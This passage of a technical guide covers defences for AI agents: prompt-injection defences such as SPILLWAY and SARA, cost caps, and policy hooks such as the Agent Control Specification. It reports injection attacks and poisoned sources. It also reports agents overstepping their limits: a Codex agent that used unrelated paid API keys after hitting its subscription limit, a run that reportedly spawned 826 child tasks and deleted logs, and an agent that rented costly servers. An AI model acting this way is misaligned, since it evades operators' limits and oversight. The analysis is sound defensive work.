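*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on the existing structure of tool responses instead of the router. An email has its sender in one field and its body in another, and planted instructions are usually in the body. SPILLWAY accepts a recipient if the user named it, or if a reading tool returned it in a field meant for identities and it doesn't also appear in free text. For the mail assistant, this permits a reply to Alice and blocks an address that appears only in the body of a message.

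SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like instructions before the agent's model reads it. A small local model in SPILLWAY can allow a refused call when the user's task seems to require it, unless the recipient's address appeared in the removed text. On AgentDojo, across three models, none of 2,847 attacks with the standard wording succeeded. Average task completion without an attack fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. In the overhead measurements, SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second to a run.

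Lim and colleagues also ran ROPE with its original router on seven groups of tasks. ROPE let some attacks through in three groups, at rates of up to 4.8%, while SPILLWAY let none through in any group. SPILLWAY also completed more tasks under attack in every group. However, SPILLWAY's own developers ran these tests, and the scoring counts only the kind of attack it was built to stop, in which an action is sent to a target the user never named. Attacks that only alter content, such as the phishing link to Alice, are excluded.

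One of SPILLWAY's text-removal rules also matches the exact template that the standard AgentDojo attack uses, which would make that attack unusually easy to stop. In a test with one model, the recipient check by itself also let nothing through, so the zero rate doesn't depend on this rule alone. Against attacks from a program trained to generate them, SPILLWAY's rate was 0.6%.

The sender field is the weak point, because an attacker who writes to the user from their own address appears in it legitimately. Lim and colleagues tried this on 126 combinations of tasks. Only one attack worked without a defence, and SPILLWAY blocked it, but one blocked attack is very little evidence. Developers must also declare which arguments of each new tool name a target, and the scheme fails if a tool's supplier puts false values in the identity fields.

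### A suggested action and an authorised one

An agent may copy an attacker's address into records it later trusts. Suppose a message tells the agent to forward a report to an outside address, and the agent saves that address as a contact. When it later looks up the contact, the address seems to come from the user's own records. ROPE guards against this by restricting what the agent can write into those records. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a system called SARA that instead tracks where the suggestion came from.

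SARA starts from the observation that an agent often has to act on what it reads. If the user asks it to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to get the report's file number from a search. The search result may also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The file number fills in a detail of an action the user authorised, whereas the request suggests an action the user did not authorise.

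An isolated model reads each tool response and records any action the response suggests, along with the addresses or other values involved, without judging whether the suggestion is malicious. Once a suggestion is recorded, each later call with outside effects must be supported by the user's request or the results of earlier authorised calls. If an address first appeared in a suggestion, its reappearance in those results does not count as support. Without this last rule, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

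The table brings together results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn from two sets of tests.

| Tests by | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | none | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| | ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | none | 65.0% | 16.1% |
| | CaMeL | 25.3% | 0.12% |
| | SARA | 56.0% | 0.17% |

The two undefended agents ran the same model on the same benchmark, yet their results differ widely. Ma and colleagues used one attack wording, whereas the SARA figures average four, which may explain some of the gap in attack success but not the gap in completed tasks. It is therefore safer to compare each defence with the undefended agent from the same tests. ROPE completed 79% as many tasks as its undefended agent, SARA 86% and CaMeL 39%, though CaMeL completed no AgentDyn task in Ma and colleagues' tests.

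SARA increased the amount of text the models had to read by a factor of 1.9 on AgentDojo and 2.2 on AgentDyn. Its models also read the attacker's words and make judgements about meaning, so it does not offer the kind of proof that ROPE does.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

All of these systems depend on recognising calls that the user didn't authorise, but authorised calls can also cause harm. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private access key, so the agent publishes the key. The researchers, at Brown University, saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

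There was no attacker, and the user had asked for both actions. An allow-list would include both tools, a schema would accept the arguments, and a check on their origin would trace them to the user. *AGATE* (2026) says more generally that each operation in a harmful sequence can be legitimate, and that the order, arguments and authorisation determine whether the sequence crosses a boundary. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) adds that the problem arises wherever a harness judges calls one at a time, not only with the Model Context Protocol.

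A harness could keep a history of the session and require approval to publish anything after the agent has touched a file that contains a key. Coding agents touch such files often, so users would soon tire of the approval requests. Scanning the project for keys just before publication is less intrusive and would probably have caught this one, because many keys have a recognisable format, but confidential prices and customers' names do not. Adam and colleagues doubt that any fixed policy can handle these cases short of a blanket ban, such as blocking network access, which users would quickly disable.

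Their own proposal is to analyse each tool's code automatically and list its effects, such as reading files or sending data over a network. Small sandboxes inside the tool then enforce the policy for the current request. The analysis would also reveal effects that a tool's description omits, such as a file-writing tool sending usage data to its supplier. But the proposal assumes the policy already exists. In the case of the copied key, somebody would still have to write a rule that distinguishes publishing the key from all the harmless publications.

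### Who writes the rules

Writing such rules by hand is slow, and they go out of date as tools change. ROPE's tests show that results depend heavily on how well the rules fit the task. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, requiring every sensitive value to appear in the user's request stopped all the attacks but allowed the agent to finish only 18.3% of tasks. Accepting values from anywhere raised task completion to 35.0% but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. With a fixed default for each argument, the agent finished 25.0% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. With the router, which adjusted the defaults to each request, it finished 36.7% of tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

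Having a model draft the table of sensitive arguments saves labour, but people still need to review it, because an argument missing from the table gets no protection. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the table for each set of tools, then checked it themselves. Checking for omissions is manageable for a mail assistant with three tools, but much harder for a coding agent, whose shell can run any program on the machine.

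Some requests give almost no detail from which to write a rule. For example, "John just sent me an email about updating our repository, could you follow his instructions" names neither an action nor a file. SARA excludes requests to carry out whatever an outside text says. ROPE can handle this request because the platform can verify that the email came from John's account. In tests, ROPE completed the task where two rival defences failed. This check protects the user from strangers, but not from John or anyone who has broken into his account.

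## An accounting agent's $50,000 hour, and how cost caps work

A harness can check every call correctly and still let a run do harm, because individually acceptable calls can add up to an unacceptable total. A report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, although no attacker was involved.

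### One corrupted value

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the most detailed account. A global financial-services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent called a formatting tool on a record with a corrupted null, the marker a database uses for a missing value, and the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, and each attempt set off more paid calls.

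Churchill, who writes for a small consultancy, credits these details to Mandiant's report. Help Net Security's summary includes the calls, the bill and the disruption, but not the null value or the formatting tool, so the cause is less certain than the size of the bill. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) doesn't cover the case, which must therefore come from a later edition.

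The sequence is plausible because a model can respond to a tool's error message by retrying the call. Retrying helps when a server is briefly busy, but no number of retries will fix a corrupted value. Churchill wants agents to stop and hand such a record to a person. The harness can enforce that rule by counting failures and ending the run.

The totals work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. In a single loop, the model makes one call at a time, and it can rarely read its context and write a reply in a quarter of a second. Either several calls were running at once, or each model step triggered many calls to some other paid service.

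The price is also high, since at $4 per million tokens, $3.30 would pay for a model to read about 825,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a similar price of about $2 a call in the case of a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. Neither source on the accounting agent identifies the service that charged so much. Churchill writes that the agent had no hard limit to halt it, but neither source explains how the run was stopped or whether the company had to pay the whole bill.

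Churchill blames the disruption on the agent's write access and argues that an agent limited to proposing corrections could not have changed live data. He may be right, but thousands of rapid queries can slow a database for other users even if none of them changes a row. A read-only key therefore might not have prevented the disruption, and it would not have reduced the bill.

### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

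Most runaway agents are much slower than this one, but their costs can still climb quickly, because the harness resends the whole context at every step. Suppose the first context has s tokens and each step adds d more. Step 1 reads s tokens, step 2 reads s + d, and step n reads s + (n − 1)d. Adding these up gives the total for n steps:

```
tokens read = ns + dn(n − 1)/2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table assumes a first context of 5,000 tokens, 2,000 more at each step, and a price of $4 per million tokens. It leaves out the cost of the text the model writes, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

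| Steps | Tokens read | Cost | Cost with caching (assumed 90% discount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| 20 | 480,000 | $1.92 | $0.35 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | $41.60 | $4.89 |

Without caching, 100 steps cost 74 times as much as ten. With caching, the provider stores the model's work on the beginning of the context and charges less for that part when the next call starts with the same text. Discounts vary, but assuming 90%, the 100-step run costs less than an eighth of its full price. It still costs 35 times as much as a ten-step run with the same discount, because caching reduces the squared term but doesn't remove it.

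The discount also applies only to the context before the first change. If the harness deletes an old tool response to save space, the provider must reprocess everything after it at full price. Deleting or summarising old text can still be worthwhile during a long run, and is unavoidable once the context reaches the model's maximum length. But if a summary omits failed attempts, the model may well repeat them.

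OWASP gives a similar warning in its 2026 list. In the example that SC Media quotes, the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the increase is steady, those 100 turns cost about $25, three quarters of it in the second half. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit. The total reaches hundreds of dollars only over many sessions or very long ones.

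### A source that always suggests more work

An attacker can lengthen an agent's run by poisoning a source that the agent consults. OWASP calls one version of this agent-tool fan-out, and the security company Forcepoint simulated it in September 2026. Its research agent looked up a topic and received an answer and a padded list of related topics to investigate. Each of those lookups returned more topics. SC Media reports that the agent made 500 tool calls and spent $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow one topic into the next, and a circuit breaker, which ends a run when tasks multiply too fast. That agent made one call and spent $0.02.

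These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure real costs. Forcepoint, which sells security products, simulated the lookup instead of using a live website, and chose both the price of $0.02 per call and the ceiling of 500 calls. The $10 is those two numbers multiplied together. Jyotika Singh, who wrote up the simulation, told SC Media that removing the ceiling could raise the cost by orders of magnitude. That is plausible, especially because a fixed price per call ignores the growing context. Forcepoint says it has not yet seen this attack in the real world.

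The protected agent's $0.02 run isn't clearly a success either, because an agent that stops after one lookup may not have answered the user's question. So tests of cost caps, like tests of injection defences, need to count completed tasks.

Still, the scenario shows a gap in the defences against injection. The planted list need not contain a command, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may find none. Nor need it make the agent send data to a stranger. The user asked for research, the agent's instructions tell it to follow up related items, and each lookup uses a permitted tool with valid arguments. A limit on the number of lookups works even if nobody recognises the list as an attack.

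Singh also describes a prompt that leads a model to produce far more reasoning than an ordinary question needs. The extra cost can all come from one call, so limiting the number of calls would not prevent it. The harness would have to limit the number of tokens the model may write per call.

### What a cap can count

A cost cap can limit any of several quantities, but each choice leaves some kind of spending uncovered. The limits in this table are examples, not recommendations.

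| Cap on | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 passes through the loop | One step that sets off dozens of paid calls |
| Tokens | 500,000 per run | Charges from paid tools and rented servers |
| Money | $5 per run | Anything whose price the harness doesn't know |
| Time | 10 minutes per run | Very fast spending |
| Calls per tool | 3 failures of the formatting tool | A switch to a different tool |

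A step cap is the easiest to add because the harness only has to count steps. Its weakness is that some steps cost much more than others. In the example above, doubling the cap from 10 steps to 20 more than triples the possible cost. Also, if the network software automatically retries a failed request three times before reporting an error, one tool call becomes four requests, and the provider may charge for all of them.

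A time cap suits an agent that is stuck waiting but would have done little for the accounting company. At its average rate, the company's agent would have spent about $8,300 in ten minutes. A cap of 200 paid calls would have limited the bill to less than $700.

A money cap directly limits the operator's spending, but it fails when the tokens are free. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, had free access to some models when one of its researchers accidentally exposed an access key. Attackers used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them. According to The Stack, METR explained that it had no natural spending ceiling because it wasn't paying. This was theft, but a money cap would also fail to stop a runaway agent looping on free credits, which a token cap would stop.

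It makes sense to give most agents a money cap, a step cap and a low limit on repeated failures. If Churchill is right about the cause, the failure limit would probably have stopped the accounting agent first. The money cap limits spending when something goes wrong that nobody predicted.

### Checking before the call

Suppose an agent has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.93. The next model call could cost up to $0.20, which would bring the total to $1.13, so the harness should refuse the call.

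The harness can work out that maximum before it sends anything. It knows how long the context is, and it can tell the provider how many tokens the model may write. If the context has 10,000 tokens at $4 per million, reading it costs $0.04. If the model may write up to 8,000 tokens at $20 per million, its output costs at most $0.16. The check then looks like this:

```
most = input_tokens * input_price + max_output_tokens * output_price

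if spent + reserved + most > cap:
    stop the run and notify a person
else:
    reserved = reserved + most
    make the call
    reserved = reserved - most
    spent = spent + actual_cost
```

The reservation matters when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the agent has spent $0.70 and starts two calls that could each cost $0.20. Each fits under the cap when checked alone, but together they could bring the total to $1.10. With a reservation, the harness counts the first call's $0.20 before it checks the second. ToolFence reserves one use of a permit before each call for much the same reason.

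This kind of check is cautious and can refuse a call that would have stayed within the budget. The refused call might have produced only 500 tokens and cost $0.05. The harness could instead lower the output limit to 1,500 tokens, so that the call costs at most the remaining $0.07. But the model might then reach the limit before finishing its answer, and the user would pay for something unusable.

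Many harnesses check only after each call, when the exact cost is available. In this example, at $0.93, the harness would allow the call and stop at no more than $1.13. This is reasonable for a single loop of cheap calls. It works badly when one call can be very expensive or when hundreds are running at once, because all the calls already in progress still add to the bill.

The harness should run the same check before calling paid tools, though their prices can be harder to predict. A cloud database, for example, may charge by how much data a query scans, which the harness cannot determine in advance. The harness can base the check on the largest scan the database's settings allow, or block the query if there is no maximum.

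### Alerts and automatic top-ups

Many settings that look like spending caps only send a message. In the summer of 2026, Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, found that OpenAI was charging his card $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Albergotti (2026) writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* that he had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project. The agent began reviewing the same data over and over on a computer he could reach only remotely. He was travelling with a poor connection and did not check on the agent. The bill came to almost $500, and OpenAI gave him no refund.

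His account held prepaid credit, but OpenAI's system bought another $5 whenever the balance ran low, and he had never limited how often it could do so. Without automatic top-ups, the prepaid credit would have acted as a cap and stopped the run within a few dollars. Codex's explanation that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally" is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

Limits that users set may also fail to stop the spending. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a bulk job to analyse images and video. The organisation's account had a $600 spending limit, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic top-ups. Its bill for July was $812.47. On one day, a Codex agent made 1,917 requests for about $453, or $0.24 each, and triggered three automatic top-ups. The developer could not see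 how the limit worked internally, but concluded that it had acted as a notification rather than a cap that stops spending.

Cloud providers' billing data also arrives late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that Amazon's cost figures can lag by up to 24 hours, and that its budget controls rely on those figures. Even a control that stops spending automatically may therefore act a day too late. If the accounting company had relied on such data, its agent could have spent the whole $50,000 before the first warning. On Google Cloud, an attacker with an exposed key ran up a bill of more than $18,000 despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

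Alerts on activity are faster than alerts on cost. InfoQ notes that Amazon's activity log records a new server or a model call within minutes, while the charge for it may take a day to appear. Mandiant similarly advises companies to watch for sudden changes in token use. Such alerts help with a problem that develops over hours, but the accounting agent cost more than $800 a minute, and anyone alerted would have needed time to read the message, find the agent and shut it down.

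Somebody also has to be responsible for reading the alerts. Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely review how agents work. Albergotti had only himself to rely on, and he was taking a break from his computer.

### Spending outside the cap

The developer on OpenAI's forum had one limit that worked. The agent ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and OpenAI stopped serving it through that subscription when it used up its allowance. But the project's folder also contained access keys for OpenAI's and Google's pay-as-you-go services, and the agent wrote programs that used those keys to continue the work at the developer's expense. The instructions had forbidden using the ChatGPT website but did not mention the paid services, because the developer had never considered using them.

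As in the PocketOS deletion, the agent got past an obstacle by using a key intended for something else. A cap in the harness limits only the spending that the harness can track. The developer now tells agents to stop at a usage limit and make no paid calls, which may help, but removing the keys from the folder is more dependable. A forum commenter suggested that Codex ask for approval before it switches from a subscription to a paid service, with a maximum amount for the task.

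An agent can also spend money on things other than models. In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure. According to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), it introduced itself on 9 May as "a friendly AI agent" and asked the administrators to register it. Its operator wanted an index of the network within a week and had given the agent a key to Amazon's cloud.

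According to InfoQ, the key had full access. The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and services to share the load between them. It then submitted its deployment plan repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole setup. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30 to their card. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

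Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is probably a joke. Lan Tian reports that the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have picked a smaller server, but it could still have used the key to rent the large ones.

A cap on the agent's tokens would have covered only the text the model read and wrote while ordering the servers. It might have prevented some of the duplicates if it had stopped the agent early enough. But stopping an agent doesn't switch off the servers it has rented, which continue to cost money.

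The cap therefore has to be in the cloud account. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account, with rules that stop it from renting expensive types of server. Amazon can apply these rules when the agent requests a server, so the delay in billing data doesn't matter. The rules should also limit the number of servers, since an agent that keeps resubmitting its plan could rent many small ones. An automatic expiry time on each server would shut down any that the agent leaves running.

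### Child tasks and a reported $78,000 run

Some agents start other agents, often called child tasks, and a cap on the first agent may not cover them. The largest reported figure, $78,000, comes from Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*. Cross reports that on 10 July 2026 a Codex user asked the agent to check a product's interface, and that it created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model, and expanded the job into security, auditing and release work. The user had no spending limits or alerts.

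This case is unconfirmed. The $78,000 is an estimate, and the agent reportedly deleted most of the logs that could have supported it. Cross says that 104 of the child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Those tasks alone would have cost almost $600,000 at the $4 per million used above, or about $59,000 with the assumed caching discount. The estimate is therefore possible if nearly all the tokens were cached text that the models kept rereading. The counters may also have counted some tokens more than once.

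Even if the figure is correct, a run with 826 child tasks is a multi-agent system, so it isn't a good guide to what one looping agent can spend. It is more useful as a warning about how to apply a cap. If the harness had limited each child task to $100, the run could have spent $82,600 without exceeding any of those limits. The first agent and all its child tasks need to share one budget.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) describes a Codex token budget that covers an agent and every child task it starts. Codex adds reminders of how much is left as the budget runs low, and aborts the current turn when it runs out.

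Child tasks can also be expensive from their first step. In a forum post titled *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user compared two similar jobs, one that started 360 child tasks from a long conversation and one that started 352 from a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much as the second, which the user attributed to each child task receiving a copy of the earlier conversation. This is one person's comparison, but the cost formula also predicts an increase, because copying the conversation makes s larger for every child task.

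### When a cap stops useful work

A cap can do damage if it ends a run partway through a task. If the accounting agent had recorded a payment in one account but not yet in the other, stopping it there would have left the ledger out of balance. Databases can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Emails the agent has already sent and servers it has already rented can't be grouped this way.

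Warnings before the limit can help, because the model may use its last few steps to save its work and record what remains to be done. But warnings are only text in the context, and the model may ignore them. A harness can make a clean finish more likely by reserving part of the budget. For example, once the agent has spent $0.80 of its $1.00, the harness can refuse new work and allow only the calls needed to save or undo what the agent has done.

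The right size for a cap depends on what normal runs cost, which the operator can learn from records of earlier runs. A cap just above the average will interrupt many legitimate tasks, and users who are often interrupted will ask the operator to raise or remove it. Each step also costs more than the last, so doubling the cap doesn't double the number of steps. With the figures from the first table and no caching, $1.00 pays for 13 steps and $2.00 for 20. Splitting a long task into several short runs, each with a fresh context, may be cheaper than raising the cap.

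An attacker can also use up a budget on purpose. A cap prevents the poisoned research source from running up an enormous bill, but the source can still keep the agent from finishing. The harm is greater if many people share one budget. Suppose a company allows its agents $100 a day in total, and a poisoned page makes each run that reads it spend $10. Ten such runs would leave everyone in the company without an agent until the next day.

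Separate limits for each run and each employee contain the damage. If a run can spend at most $1 and an employee at most $5 a day, the same page can exhaust the budget of an employee who keeps consulting it, but the others can keep working. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* (2026) reports that Forcepoint recommends budgets for each access key, user and team. The company still needs an overall limit, because a page that many employees read could use up many small budgets on the same day.

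For most agents, an interrupted task is a much smaller loss than an unlimited bill. That may not be true of an agent that watches for fraud or keeps a service running, because an attacker might want it to stop. Its operator could set a higher cap and have a person on call to extend it, or have a simple fixed program take over the essential work when the agent reaches its cap.

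## The Agent Control Standard: checks between the model and its tools

A company may want every agent it uses to follow one rule, such as "ask a person before deleting a database", but at present it usually has to write that rule separately for each product. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, lists six agents, including Cursor and Claude Code, whose makers have each designed their own hooks, which are points where the harness pauses the loop and runs a check. The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve this problem, because it has no built-in step for deciding whether a call may run, as Microsoft pointed out in April 2026.

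Two projects now offer a common form for these checks: OWASP's Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. Both are abbreviated ACS.

### Two projects with the same initials

The standard became public as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the founding contributors. Michael Bargury, who investigated the attack on Cline, co-created the standard. He is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents, and the standard's launch announcement names him and a Zenity colleague among the project's coordinators. On 2 September, OWASP announced that it had received the standard as a donation. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an unfinished document with the same three layers, is probably an earlier version of the same standard.

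The Instrument layer controls what the agent does. It defines hooks for events such as receiving a message, calling a tool, storing a memory or starting another agent. At each hook, the harness sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which returns a verdict. In one example from the earlier document, an agent queries a database for all its data on every customer, and the Guardian Agent limits the query to the names and numbers of a hundred customers. In another, it refuses a request for 1,000 generated images because they would cost more than $50. The Guardian Agent need not be a language model. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation of a project that follows the earlier document, assigns the job to a policy engine.

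The Trace layer sets a common format for recording these events. Inspect keeps the Agent Bill of Materials, an inventory of the models, tools, memory stores and data sources that an agent uses, and updates it as they change. For PocketOS, such an inventory would have shown that the agent had a shell, but probably not the forgotten key, because a key in an unrelated file isn't a component of the agent.

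Microsoft's specification followed in June 2026 as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a free collection of controls. It deals mainly with deciding whether a step may proceed, while other parts of the toolkit handle identity, sandboxing and audit logs.

The two projects appear to be independent. Microsoft doesn't mention the standard in its introduction to the specification, and the standard's founders didn't mention Microsoft in their launch announcement. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists how the toolkit's version differs from "upstream ACS", meaning the original it was copied from. That original is almost certainly Microsoft's own first release rather than the standard, because Microsoft's introduction describes the main feature the developers removed, a way of attaching redactions to a verdict.

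The projects also use different names for their hooks and verdicts, so a company would have to translate a policy written for one before using it with the other. Microsoft has published the more detailed account of how a check works.

### One reply to Alice, checked at eight points

Suppose that the user asks the mail assistant to tell Alice that three o'clock is fine. Microsoft defines eight points at which the harness can consult a policy:

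1. `agent_startup`: the harness submits the assistant's configuration before the session begins. A policy could refuse to start a mail assistant that has a shell.
2. `input`: it submits the user's request before the model reads it.
3. `pre_model_call`: it submits the whole context before sending it to the model.
4. `post_model_call`: it submits the model's output before acting on it.
5. `pre_tool_call`: it submits the tool's name and arguments before running `send_message`.
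6. `post_tool_call`: it submits the mail server's response before adding it to the context.
7. `output`: it submits the final answer before the user sees it. A policy here could remove an image link like the one that carried data out in EchoLeak.
8. `agent_shutdown`: it submits a summary of the session for the audit log.

The four points around the model and its tools recur on every pass through the loop. To answer Alice, the assistant finds her message, reads it and sends the reply, which takes three tool calls and four model calls. With a policy at every point, the harness would consult the policy 18 times.

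Most agents don't need that many checks. Microsoft's example, an email agent that isn't allowed to email outsiders, has a policy only at `pre_tool_call`. Fixed rules add little delay. In Microsoft's internal tests of the toolkit, a check with a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond. A policy that called a classifier or another model at all 18 points would be much slower.

### What a policy reads and what it can decide

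The policy receives the same kinds of information at each point, but the contents differ. The table shows example inputs just before the assistant sends the reply and just after it fetches Alice's message.

| Information | Before `send_message` | After `read_message` |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check is happening | `pre_tool_call` | `post_tool_call` |
| Target, the thing to judge | Recipient, subject and body | The text of Alice's message |
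| Snapshot, the wider situation | The user's identity, earlier calls, approvals, labels on data read so far | The same, as it stood after the fetch |
| Annotations, evidence from other programs | A model's opinion on whether the reply fits the request | A classifier's score for planted instructions |
| Tool details | Name, labels and clearance | Name, labels and clearance |

The snapshot makes these checks more flexible than an access key with fixed permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that posts meeting summaries to Slack. Posting is safe until the agent reads a confidential document, after which the same call could leak confidential information. A server that checks only the key would allow the call in either case, but a policy can block it after the agent reads the document if the harness records what the agent has read.

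The reply that told Alice the company's top price passed the allow-list, the schema and the recipient check. If the harness had labelled the email containing the price as confidential, a policy could have held any later message to an outsider, including that reply. It would also have held harmless messages, because the label shows only that the agent has read confidential material, not whether a message contains any.

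The policy returns a verdict, and the harness has to carry it out.

| Verdict | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Allow | Proceeds with the step |
| Warn | Proceeds, and records or displays a warning |
| Deny | Blocks the step |
| Escalate | Sends the step for approval, or blocks it if no approval system is available |
| Transform | Proceeds with an altered version, such as a text with the secrets removed |

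The first release had only four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate), with redaction as an extra instruction. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the toolkit's current documentation, adds transform as a separate verdict.

Microsoft leaves the loop to the harness, so the harness's developer has to decide how often the model may try again after a denied call. Without a limit, an agent could keep rewording a forbidden call until one version passed the check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier reviews its actions. After a refusal, the harness gives the model the reason and lets it look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness returns the decisions to the user.

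### A policy for the mail assistant

The policy below combines several controls from earlier cases. Its numbers are invented. The harness applies the rules from top to bottom, and the first verdict it reaches is final.

```
before a tool call:
    if tool is not list_messages, read_message or send_message:
        deny
    if spent is missing, or spent + most_next_call > 1.00:
        deny
    if tool is send_message:
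        if sent_today is missing, or sent_today >= 20:
            deny
        if recipient did not write the message being answered:
            escalate
        if the agent has read confidential mail
           and recipient is outside the company:
            escalate
    allow

after a tool call:
    if injection_score > 0.8:
        warn
    allow

before the user sees the answer:
    if the answer contains an image link:
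        transform: remove the link
    allow
```

The policy takes the recipient from the target, the spending and message count from the snapshot, and the injection score from the annotations. It refuses `delete_message` outright but prompts the user about a new recipient, because the user may well want to write to someone new.

The rule on planted instructions only triggers a warning, because a classifier will sometimes flag an ordinary email, and denying the response would prevent the assistant from reading it. Poisoned text therefore still reaches the model, and the rules on sending have to limit its effects.

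### Determinism, memory and errors

Microsoft designed its policy runtime, the program that evaluates these rules, to be deterministic, so the same policy, snapshot and annotations always produce the same verdict. A developer can save a dangerous call, such as PocketOS's volume deletion, and check after every policy change that the runtime still refuses it. After an incident, an investigator can rerun a decision to find the rule that allowed the call. Neither method is reliable when a language model makes the whole decision, because it may return different verdicts for the same input.

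Annotations weaken this guarantee in practice. If a model rates the same email 0.79 on one run and 0.81 on another, the policy above will warn on only one of them. The runtime still treats identical inputs identically, but the score is part of the input and it changed between runs. An investigator therefore needs the saved score as well as the email.

The runtime is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one check that could affect the next. An operator can restart it or run many copies without losing anything, and one user's session can't influence a decision about another's. Testing is also easier because a tester can write a single snapshot instead of replaying a whole session.

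The harness must therefore store the history. Microsoft's examples include earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data the agent has seen. The harness must also track spending, which Microsoft doesn't list, because a policy can enforce a $1.00 cap only if it receives the amount spent so far. That amount should include money reserved for calls still in progress. Without the running total, a stateless check could have allowed every one of the accounting agent's 15,000 calls.

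If something goes wrong, such as a classifier not responding or a mistake in the policy preventing it from running, the runtime fails closed, meaning it returns deny. If the harness carried on without the check, an attacker would have a reason to break the check, perhaps by sending a message too long for the classifier to process. The drawback of failing closed is that a faulty classifier can stop all the agent's work, as an exhausted budget can.

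Failing closed doesn't catch all missing data. In Rego, one of the policy languages Microsoft supports, a condition that refers to missing data usually causes no error, and the rule containing it doesn't apply. If the policy allows calls by default, a harness that doesn't supply `spent` effectively disables the cost cap. The rules on spending and on the number of messages therefore begin by testing whether the figure is missing.

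### When to ask a person

An escalate verdict is only useful if the person who receives it reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for this figure. It published the figure to introduce auto mode, an alternative in which a classifier does the reviewing.

Users can have a high acceptance rate and still be paying attention. If 93 of every 100 commands were harmless, someone who read each one carefully would accept 93%. To measure attention, researchers have to know which commands users should have refused.

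Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that meets this condition. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

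This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, although Anthropic was using it to justify a change to its product. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them. A developer whose own database was at risk might be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is probably the more useful result for designers, because the testers had equally little to lose throughout.

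Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By August, users were accepting 97% of prompts, and about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands skip approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval turned off entirely.

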